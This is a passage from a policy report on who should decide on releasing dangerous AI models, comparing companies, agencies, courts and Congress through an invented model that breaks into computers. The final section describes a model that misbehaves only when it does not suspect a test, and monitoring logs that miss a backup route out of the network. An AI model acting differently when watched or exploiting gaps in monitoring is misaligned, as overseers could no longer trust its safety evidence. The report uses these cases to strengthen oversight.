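| External auditor | Assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
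| Independent board committee | Oversees both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aims to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The Accord gives no outside body the power to block a release. It also sets no penalty for breaking a commitment, although Trump called the agreement "morally binding." The board committee has the most power under the Accord, which does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

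In the hypothetical application, an auditor might find that the tests left out an old type of network. The committee could hold back the model until the developer had tested it on that type, or accept a promise to do so after release. The Accord doesn't require the company to publish the audit, so the owners of the computers at risk might never learn of the decision.

The arrangement still gives directors information they might not otherwise get. An executive who releases a model despite an auditor's written warning takes a larger personal and legal risk than one who was never warned. The Accord also allows for its commitments to become law later. Congress could then add a rule barring companies from releasing a model while a serious finding remains unresolved.

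### Private certifiers

A private certifier is an outside organization that examines a developer or model and decides whether to certify it. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's support, would have let the state designate such organizations. Developers that earned a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The scheme was voluntary, so a developer that was refused a certificate could still have released its model. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. California did pass a disclosure law, SB 53, but it does not provide for certificates.

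Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to seek review without a government order, and the state doesn't have to hire a large staff of AI experts. But if a certifier wrongly approved the invented model, that protection could leave the owners of the computers to bear their $25 million in losses. Certifiers that depend on developers for business would also have a reason to be lenient, since a developer refused by one could try another.

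The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could not forbid a release either. A legislature that wanted any such certifier to decide on releases would have to make certification a condition of release.

### Agencies

An agency can have the power to block a release by any developer, so a careful company would not lose customers to a less careful one. Supporters often point to aircraft certification. In the United States, a new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate approving its design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets published standards and get further approval for major changes. An AI agency could certify one version of a model in the same way, and every copy could then run under that certificate.

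The comparison is weakest on the conditions of use. Engineers know a great deal about the air an airliner will fly through, whereas the hypothetical model works in networks that each customer has set up differently. A certificate would therefore have to specify the kinds of network as well as the model, because the model's break-in rate may depend most on the network.

An agency with a veto can prevent a great deal of harm, as the thalidomide case shows. In September 1960, an American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Under the law then, the company could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, and each request for more data restarted the 60-day period. She still hadn't approved the drug in late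 1961, when doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

Kelsey had no financial interest in the drug and the law let her refuse it, but she had to act again before each deadline. The NSA would be in a similar position under the American AI Security Act.

The FAA's record with the Boeing 737 MAX is less encouraging. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and Boeing staff withheld information about a flight control system that could push the nose of the plane down. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the system. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash in March 2019 brought the number of deaths to 346.

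An AI agency could easily become as dependent on developers, who have the models, the training records and most of the specialists. The government has some expertise of its own, including the Commerce Department's AI safety researchers and the NSA's secret knowledge of cyberattacks. The agency would need enough specialists to run its own tests, because if it only read the developer's results, it would probably repeat the developer's mistakes.

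Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models for 45 days before release. This would give the board time to find dangers, but if a developer may release its model on day 46 whatever the board has found, the board can only advise and delay the release. To decide whether a model is released, the board would need a rule that the model can't be released without its consent, or at least the power to extend the wait until the developer has fixed the problem.

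Politics can push an agency toward either approving or blocking a deployment. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes federal AI policy under Trump as intended to sustain an AI boom, and Trump dismissed calls to slow the technology as "negative forces." Officials in such an administration may hesitate to block a valuable product, but they may also be too quick to block one from a company they dislike.

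Anthropic has reason to worry about the second possibility. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls forced the company to cut off access to two of its models on June 12. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the company restored access the next day. A company with that history could reasonably want someone outside the administration to decide, though these events don't prove that politics influenced the June order, which may have been justified.

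### Judges

The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, but they serve for life, so an administration can't dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. Judges also have nothing to gain from a model's success. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, would prefer that independent judges decide.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would have a federal judge decide whether to suspend a dangerous AI model. Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. According to CNA, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their most capable models. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could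 then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Neither the department nor any other federal agency could suspend it on its own, Business Today notes, even if Commerce officials were certain of the danger.

The judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

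A judge can't run tests or open an investigation, so they would depend on what Commerce, the evaluator and the developer presented in court. Courts handle technical disputes, including those over patents and medicines, by hearing experts from both sides, which works better when each side has access to the evidence. If the developer controls the test records, Commerce may suspect a problem but have too little proof to persuade a judge.

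The draft also requires two bodies, Commerce and a judge, to agree before blocking a model. With the error rates used earlier, 5.1 of 10 unsafe models would stay in use and only 0.9 of 90 safe ones would be blocked, the same result as when either of two bodies can approve a model. If an evaluator also had to agree to the block, 6.6 of the unsafe models would stay in use. A judge who relied entirely on the department's evidence would add little protection against its mistakes, so the results would be closer to those of a single body.

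### Who has to go to court

A proposed Senate bill would use courts differently. Cruz is negotiating it with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

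Under the Senate plan, a model could stay blocked while the court considered the company's challenge, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would stay in use until the judge ordered a suspension. A court can issue a temporary order within days when the danger is obvious, but it may need weeks or months to weigh disputed technical evidence. That delay could harm the company if the model is blocked, or the public if it stays in use.

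Suppose officials suspect, after the invented model is released, that it breaks in at five times the limit, and a court needs 30 days to decide. If they are right and the model stays in use, it breaks in about 41 times in that period and causes $2.1 million of ordinary damage. If one break-in in 10,000 spreads and causes $2 billion of damage, the expected loss rises by $8.2 million, to $10.3 million. Suspending the model for 30 days costs its customers $2.5 million in lost benefits, whether or not the officials are right.

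Let q be the probability that the suspicion is right, and assume for simplicity that a safe model causes no break-ins. Suspending the model first costs less on average if

q × $10.3 million > $2.5 million

which means that q must be above about 24%. If one break-in in 1,000 spreads, the expected harm is $84 million, and suspension is cheaper whenever q is above about 3%. For a possible catastrophe, then, even a fairly weak suspicion can justify acting before the court has decided. For failures that do only ordinary damage, $2.1 million in this case, suspension would cost more than it saved even if officials were certain.

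These calculations assume that officials act in good faith. An official who wanted to hurt a company could suspend its model on a pretext, and the company would lose 30 days of business before a judge could correct the abuse. The $2.5 million also leaves out the loss of customers who don't come back after a suspension.

The division of power between the Commerce Department and the courts has already held up the Senate bill. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl News, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' near-agreement on hold. The report described a choice between requiring developers to disclose risks and giving Commerce continuing power to seek injunctions (court orders to stop). In September, Semafor considered the bill the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

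### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Critics of Anthropic's draft object first to its high threshold for government action. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. Officials would therefore have no earlier disaster of the required size to cite, and would have to persuade a judge with a forecast.

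At five times the limit, and with one break-in in 1,000 spreading, the invented model would have about a 4% chance of causing a $2 billion loss in the next 30 days. Commerce could argue that this was an intolerable imminent risk, and the developer could answer that the loss would probably not happen. The judge would have to decide whether a 4% chance was enough to qualify, and the ordinary break-ins would continue in the meantime.

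thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces comments by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Bullock calls Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Act in two important respects, because it gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a weaker emergency shutdown authority. He considers it better on evaluators' access to information and on employing auditors continuously.

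Bullock also gives the best argument for the draft. Rulemaking and emergency powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so someone who cares about safety but distrusts the executive branch might want to limit them. The AI newsletter writer thezvi disagrees. He thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

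Critics also object that the draft would override state laws on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. If the critics are right that the draft's federal powers are weak, the draft does not meet that condition. Developers would be exempt from some state rules, and Commerce would have few powers to compensate for the loss of those rules.

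thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft translated the company's published framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. The company planned to change the wording on state law, in particular to make clearer that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment, to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

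That aim is broader than the reported threshold, which requires an imminent catastrophe. If Anthropic wants courts to act earlier, the bill could let Commerce prove that safeguards are missing instead of proving that a catastrophe is imminent.

According to thezvi's summary, Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better but defended the company's overall record. He pointed out that in June he had publicly argued that the government should have the power to block releases, when few others in the industry did.

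Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The company therefore had a stake in who judges a case, what threshold the judge applies and which agency may bring the case. Its argument about political abuse may still be right, and the June suspension gives it some support. But the high threshold isn't necessary to prevent such abuse, because an independent judge could apply a lower one.

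### Comparing the candidates

| Decider | Power | Speed | Expertise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Can stop any release or internal use | Hours | Highest; their staff built and tested the model | The company profits from release |
| Board committee or trust | OpenAI's committee can delay a launch; Anthropic's board and Trust must approve only certain Risk Reports | Days to weeks, sometimes after the decision | Depends on reports from executives and auditors | May learn too late or give way to executives and investors |
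| Private certifier | Can refuse a certificate, but can't stop a release unless the law requires one | Probably weeks | Specialists in testing | May be lenient to keep developers' business |
| Agency | Can forbid a release if the law allows it | Days in an emergency; 30 to 60 days under the American AI Security Act | Varies; may have secret intelligence but depend on the developer's tests | Political pressure to approve or to block |
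| Court | Can issue a binding order, but only when someone brings a case | Days for a temporary order; weeks or months for a disputed case | Little of its own; relies on experts and evidence from both sides | Harm may continue while it decides |

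## Giving the decision to a legislature

Legislatures usually write the rules and leave individual cases to agencies and courts, but they can keep some cases for themselves. Unlike agency officials and judges, elected members answer to the people who would bear the risk of a deployment. But members have little time, few technical staff and strong party loyalties.

A law can give a legislature the decision in two ways. Under an approval rule, a deployment can't start until the legislature votes for it. Under a disapproval rule, it goes ahead after a fixed period unless the legislature votes against it. The choice of rule matters most when the legislature doesn't vote, which happens often.

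In the earlier example of 100 applications, suppose that when Congress votes, it has the same error rates as the single body, 30% for unsafe models and 10% for safe ones.

| Rule | Applications voted on in time | Unsafe models released (of 10) | Safe models blocked (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 90% | 2.7 | 17.1 |
| Disapproval | 90% | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| Approval | 40% | 1.2 | 57.6 |
| Disapproval | 40% | 7.2 | 3.6 |

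When Congress votes on only 40% of applications, the default outcome applies to the other 60%. These include nine safe models for every unsafe one, so a rule that blocks models unless Congress approves them is better only if releasing one unsafe model does more harm than blocking nine safe ones.

For the invented application, which rule is cheaper again depends on how often a break-in spreads. If one break-in in 10,000 spreads, a model that breaks in at five times the limit does $125 million of expected damage a year, a net loss of $95 million after subtracting the $30 million it is worth to customers. Blocking nine safe models costs customers $270 million, so the disapproval rule is cheaper. If one break-in in 1,000 spreads, the net loss from the unsafe model is $995 million, so the approval rule is cheaper.

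### A proposal for the government's own AI

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes an approval rule for the US executive branch's use of AI. The rule wouldn't apply to commercial releases, so the hypothetical developer could sell its model to banks and hospitals without a vote in Congress. But the FBI might need an act of Congress before using the same model to search suspects' computers.

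Congress would begin by listing "protected use cases", the government functions in which AI is most open to abuse. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. He imagines a system that combines data from many agencies, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals, but a malicious government could direct it at political opponents and away from allies.

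Congress would then ban AI from those uses unless a statute specifically allowed it. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the military out of domestic law enforcement. The law would approve in advance classes of system that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI tools that wouldn't replace many civil servants. It would also approve testing and development in advance, because without them agencies would have no finished system to propose.

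An agency would build and test a prototype, asking the relevant committees which tests they wanted to see. Congress would fund this work generously so that vendors would take part despite the risk of refusal. The president would then submit a detailed proposal describing the AI models, the safeguards, the test results, who could operate the system and for what purposes, and which changes the agency could make later. These details cover the evidence and scope of a safety case, but Congress would also need the argument that connects them.

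After negotiating changes, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill approving that one deployment. The bill could set an expiry date, require regular reports, or start with a small deployment and expand it as confidence grew. It could also cancel the approval if the agency broke any condition. The ban would still apply to every other system. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

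The penalties may be weaker than they look. O'Keefe models them on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided, and nobody is known to have been convicted under that law. The Justice Department would have to prosecute officials for doing what their own administration wanted. A later administration could bring charges, but the president could pardon the officials first.

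Updates are another difficulty. O'Keefe would let agencies maintain core functions and improve security without a new vote, but not adapt a system for riskier uses. An agency could describe replacing the underlying AI model as maintenance, although the new model might behave very differently. The legislature would have to specify in the approving statute whether such a replacement needs another vote.

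### The comparison with confirmation hearings

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent before the president appoints the heads of departments. O'Keefe argues that some AI systems deserve similar scrutiny. Soldiers and civil servants limit what a president can do, because they can refuse unlawful orders and have reason to fear prosecution if they obey, but an agency could build an AI system that always obeyed. A bad employee can also do only limited damage, while one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate confirms only senior officials because it has no time to examine everyone else. If one system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who led the department.

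O'Keefe also doubts that Congress can write all the necessary rules in advance. Even an AI system that always followed the law could exploit gaps in it. Senators can judge a nominee's character from past conduct without first defining good character in a statute, and he thinks Congress could judge an AI system in much the same way.

The first argument is more convincing because it explains why a few systems might deserve a vote when thousands of others don't. Judging an AI system's character would be harder than judging a nominee's, because the system's record would come largely from tests arranged by the agency that wants to use it. A nominee usually has a long public record, much of it from before anyone was considering the appointment.

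Confirming a nominee also takes fewer votes than passing a bill. Only the Senate votes on a nominee, and a simple majority is enough. An ordinary bill has to pass the House as well, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes to end debate. An administration with 55 reliable senators could install a department head and still fail to get the department's AI system approved. Congress could avoid this by limiting debate on such bills in advance.

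### Gridlock and a congressional AI office

O'Keefe thinks the main objection to an approval rule is that Congress is unpopular, deadlocked and badly equipped to judge complex technology, so the rule could leave the government unable to use AI where it needs it. Some members of Congress share these doubts. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, told an April meeting he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense limits on AI.

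O'Keefe accepts the concerns as reasonable but expects disaster if the executive branch automates itself without closer supervision. He points out that early Congresses set troop numbers and even daily rations, and that Congress is still involved in major defense purchases.

He would also create a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until it cut the office's funding in 1995. The new office would have a permanent group of technical experts and separate staffs for the majority and minority parties, so that members of each party had advisers they trusted. The majority would get more funding, with protections for the minority, and some nonpartisan staff would serve both. The office could run its own tests, but it would rely heavily on tests by agencies and outside groups and would need to be able to find flaws in those tests. Members could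 try prototypes there, and cleared staff could examine classified systems.

Such an office could explain a test to members, which would help with the lack of expertise, but it would do little about the deadlock because it couldn't make them vote. O'Keefe himself doesn't expect the extra resources to be enough to revive Congress.

### Why one chamber can't veto alone

Congress has less to do under a disapproval rule, because it can ignore the cases that don't worry it. Until 1983, it could also disapprove easily, through the legislative veto. A law would give the executive branch a power but let both chambers, one chamber or even a committee chairman cancel particular decisions without the president's signature. More than 200 statutory provisions included such a veto, according to *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2025), a study of how Congress lost control of arms exports.

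The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge decided in 1974 to let him stay in the United States. In December 1975 the House voted to cancel that decision and similar ones for five other people. The Court ruled on June 23, 1983, that the vote was a legislative act because it changed people's legal rights. The Constitution allows Congress to do that only if both chambers pass the same measure and send it to the president, whose veto they can override by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

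Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had done a court's job, deciding whether particular people met a legal standard, without giving them the protections of a court. A congressional vote on whether one company's model met a published safety standard would raise the same concern.

Since *Chadha*, Congress has needed a joint resolution to disapprove a decision, and the president can veto it. If the president wants a deployment, its opponents would therefore need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, but if the law requires Congress to approve the deployment first, they could block it in either house.

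| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | What opponents need to stop a deployment the president wants |
|---|---|---|
| One-chamber veto (unconstitutional) | It goes ahead | A majority in one chamber |
| Disapproval by joint resolution | It goes ahead | Two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes |
| Approval by ordinary statute | It stays blocked | 41 senators who refuse to end debate, or a majority of the House |
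| Approval with limited debate | It stays blocked | A majority in either chamber |

In January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. If deployments required congressional approval, Democrats could refuse any that the Trump administration wanted. If deployments could proceed unless Congress disapproved, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

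### Arms sales

Congress has had a disapproval rule for arms sales for half a century. The president has to notify Congress 30 days before completing a large sale to most countries, or 15 days before one to NATO members and a few other allies, and Congress can forbid the sale during that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 274 disapproval resolutions introduced since 1974. Only one became law, in 1985, and it delayed a sale to Jordan without blocking it. As of March 2026, Congress had never blocked a sale this way, according to the Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

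The president's veto explains only part of this record. In 1981, when simple majorities in both chambers could still block a sale, the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar planes to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48. Congress adopted the present rule in February 1986. Later that year, both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate came one vote short of overriding him. In 2019, President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate again failed to override.

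Recent attempts have not got as far. In April 2026 the Senate voted 59 to 40 and 63 to 36 not to take up two resolutions against sales of bulldozers and bombs to Israel, according to Reuters' *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026).

Members of Congress have had more success by threatening to oppose a sale. Reagan removed Stinger missiles from the 1986 sale because of opposition in Congress. The State Department also tells the two foreign affairs committees about major sales before the formal notice, and it generally waits if a member raises serious concerns. This is only a custom, and the department can go ahead anyway.

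The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, which the law doesn't define. Giroti finds three uses of this power before 2019. Administrations of both parties have since used it many times, most recently in March 2026. One declaration, in February 2025, covered bombs for Israel that the government didn't expect to start delivering until 2028. An equally vague exception in an AI law would be open to the same use, since officials could describe almost any delay as a risk to national security. A House bill introduced in 2021 would have ended a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. That would give the president time to respond to a real crisis without letting one declaration last for years.

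The same bill and a Senate counterpart would have required Congress to approve major sales outside a group of close allies, rather than letting them proceed unless Congress disapproved. Joe Biden had proposed something similar as a senator in 1986. Supporters of the Senate version estimated that it would require votes on about 60 cases a year, many of which Congress could combine. Giroti argues that a sale that can't win a majority may be too controversial. That is a good answer for sales that members vote down, but it doesn't address sales that are blocked because Congress never gets around to voting on them.

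### The Congressional Review Act

Disapproval works much better when the president agrees with Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can pass a resolution canceling an agency's rule by simple majorities, generally within 60 legislative days, and opponents in the Senate can't filibuster it. By December 2025, 42 of these resolutions had become law, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) gives the number for each president.

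| President | Resolutions signed |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 |
| Barack Obama | 0 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 |
| Joe Biden | 3 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 22 |

Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* records that presidents vetoed another 17 resolutions, and all of those rules survived. Most of the successful resolutions cancelled rules from the previous president's administration. The act therefore lets a new government undo its predecessor's late decisions, but it is a weak check on a sitting president. If Congress could review AI certificates in the same way, a developer that obtained one in an administration's last months could lose it soon after the next president took office, even if the model was as safe as before.

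The act applies to rules, which usually cover many companies, so a certificate for one model would traditionally fall outside it. But Congress has begun to stretch the definition of a rule. In 2025 it used the act to cancel federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the waivers weren't rules. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* that a federal judge ruled in September 2026 against the administration's attempt to make the waivers subject to the act. If courts accept the wider definition, Congress might be able to cancel a single model's certificate. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a similar rule without a new law, so the developer might not be able to fix the problem and reapply.

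### The European Parliament's veto

The European Parliament has a power that the House of Representatives lost in *Chadha*. Many EU laws let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in or update details through "delegated acts". Either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can stop such an act by objecting, and the Commission can't veto the objection. They usually have two months to object, with a possible extension. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows three months, with a possible three-month extension.

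An objection needs a majority of all the Parliament's members, currently 361 of 720, so every absence or abstention helps the Commission. In July 2022, members voted on an objection to an act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. It got 278 votes, far below the 353 then needed, and the act took effect.

The European Parliament rarely objects, but a vote in September 2016 shows that politicians can sometimes catch a technical mistake. The Commission had specified how investment firms should calculate the possible returns they show to customers. Members complained that this method could make products that had regularly lost money appear profitable even in the unfavorable scenario. They rejected the act by 602 votes to 4, and the EU postponed the new requirements by a year while the Commission revised them. Members could see the flaw from a few products with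 misleading results, without checking all the mathematics, but few problems with AI safety tests are that easy to see.

Delegated acts are general rules, so the European Parliament's power to object to them wouldn't let it stop the release of a particular model. It could object if the Commission changed the computing power threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

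### The vote on Yucca Mountain

In 2002 Congress voted on whether to approve a single dangerous project, an underground nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a state could object to the president's choice of site. The objection stood unless Congress overrode it within 90 days of session, so inaction would have stopped the project.

President George W. Bush recommended the site on February 15, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected on April 8. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him on May 8. On July 9 the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution and then passed it by voice vote. Bush signed it on July 23. The Senate's Democratic leaders opposed the project, but the 1982 law let any senator call for the vote and capped debate at ten hours. An AI approval rule could include the same provisions, which would partly answer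 the objection that legislatures gridlock.

Congress decided that the nuclear waste project could continue despite the state's objection, but it left the safety decision to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the staff to examine the geology and engineering. The Energy Department still needed a license from the commission and applied for one in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the following year. No waste has gone there. Congress could also end a government AI system by refusing to fund it, but that wouldn't stop a commercial model.

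### What a legislature can judge

Yucca Mountain suggests a sensible division of work for AI. Congress could decide what a system may be used for, how much risk is acceptable and what conditions to impose. For the invented application, members could debate whether one break-in per 10,000 tasks is tolerable when the victims get none of the benefits. They could exclude hospitals, require the developer to compensate victims, or let the approval expire after a year. These questions suit Congress because statistics can't settle them and voters can remove members whose answers they dislike.

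Legislators would be poorly placed to judge whether 10,000 test runs in copies of 50 networks are good evidence about thousands of real networks. A congressional AI office could advise them, but its partisan staffs might reach opposite conclusions, and most legislators would then believe their own side. It would be better for the office's nonpartisan staff to analyze the tests.

Legislatures are also badly suited to urgent cases. The Yucca Mountain decision took more than five months from the president's recommendation, even with deadlines and limited debate. In five months, a model that broke into computers at five times the limit would enter about 208 of them and cause $10 million of ordinary damage. Congress can act faster when most members already agree, as it did when it approved weapons for Ukraine, but members are unlikely to agree like that on a disputed safety case. Recesses add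 to the problem under a disapproval rule. The review period for arms sales continues while Congress is in recess, so if a notice is sent just before a long break, the period can end with few or no working days for a vote.

The number of cases also limits what a legislature can decide. Sixty votes a year on arms sales would already burden Congress, and AI developers release and update models constantly. Congress could perhaps vote on a few major government systems, as O'Keefe proposes. For commercial models, it would do better to set the acceptable level of risk and leave individual decisions to another body.

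### Which committee would handle AI

A committee would normally examine the proposal before a vote, but Congress hasn't settled which one. Arms sales clearly belong to the two foreign affairs committees. AI policy involves national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and employment, as Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, pointed out in a September letter (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). If four committees each had to finish a review before the vote, and each had an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, all four would finish on time only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, the default outcome would apply.

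Luján asked for a select committee, a special panel that would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the existing committees. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had made a similar request two weeks earlier. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed such a committee to both candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen said he supported the idea and called for a joint committee, which would include members of both chambers.

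Other senators were less enthusiastic. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee already handles much AI legislation, said it made no sense to take the subject away from existing committees. Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1 without saying whether he supported the proposal. Three days later, lawmakers still hadn't decided, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

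The House has the same dispute. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their authority. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead the Science Committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities.

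A single committee could gain experience with each safety case it reviewed, and agencies would know where to send their proposals. But a panel that only coordinated the other committees, as Luján suggests, would leave their powers intact and might add a step before a vote. If Congress adopted an approval rule, it would need to name one committee to receive each proposal and set a deadline after which any member could call for a vote, as the Yucca Mountain law did.

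The committee would also have to decide how much of its work to do in public. In 2023 Schumer organized nine closed forums on AI for senators, which led to a report that mainly recommended more funding. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because the press and the public couldn't see why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. A committee reviewing safety cases would need some closed sessions, since a test report can reveal how to carry out an attack. It could still publish the risk it was willing to accept, the conditions it wanted and its reasons.

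## Reviewing the safety case

Members of a board or legislature rarely check test records themselves, so they depend on reviewers who do. The reviewer's main task is to look for the step where the argument fails. Checking the safety case for completeness is easier but much less useful, because a document can have every section its template requires and still rest on a bad assumption.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

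The reviewer first specifies the exact claim and the conditions it covers. "The model is safe for business customers" is too vague to test. In the invented application, the claim would be that this version of the model, with ordinary user accounts and the monitor running, breaks into an outside computer in no more than one task per 10,000. If customers could also give the model an administrator's password, trials with ordinary accounts would provide little evidence of how the model would behave for those customers.

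The next step is to trace each claim to its evidence, which can take a long time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. One subclaim is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, given the results of the company's alignment tests. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reviewer has to connect the two passages, because the limitation would weaken the subclaim.

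Suppose the hypothetical developer has run more tests and now has 30,000 clean runs, just enough to support the limit of 1 in 10,000. The runs cover many different networks, including the old type that its first tests left out. For each step of the safety case, the reviewers list the evidence and look for defeaters, which are facts that would invalidate the step.

| Claim | Developer's evidence | Possible defeater |
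|---|---|---|
| The model never broke in during 30,000 runs | Logs of outgoing connections | A route out of the network that the logs don't cover |
| The copied networks resemble real ones | A survey of customers | A common type of network that the survey missed |
| The model behaves the same way in trials and in real work | None | Signs that the model recognizes trials |
| Customers will use only the approved accounts | A clause in the contract | Customers who give the model wider access |

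The developer drew a conclusion about real work directly from the trial results, without stating the third claim. The reviewers noticed the missing step only when they wrote out the argument.

### Two defeaters in the invented application

The first defeater is that the logs are incomplete. They record connections through each network's main gateway, but some of the copied networks also have a backup link that bypasses it. The reviewers stage 20 break-ins, and only 12 appear in the logs. If the logs also include only 60% of the model's break-ins, the upper bound on its true rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 10,000 (1/0.6), and the case fails.

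The developer could extend the test to about 50,000 clean runs, which would bring the bound back down to the limit. But 20 staged break-ins give only a rough estimate of what the logs miss, and the model might choose the hidden route more often than the reviewers did. Logging the backup links and repeating the test would be better.

The second defeater comes from the model's written reasoning. In 27,000 of the 30,000 runs, the model writes that the network looks like a test because all its files were created on the same day. Suppose a model breaks in at five times the allowed rate in real work, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, its chance of a clean record over all 30,000 runs would be about 3 in 10 million. With only 3,000 runs in which it suspects nothing, the chance is 22%, so a clean record is only weak evidence against such a model.

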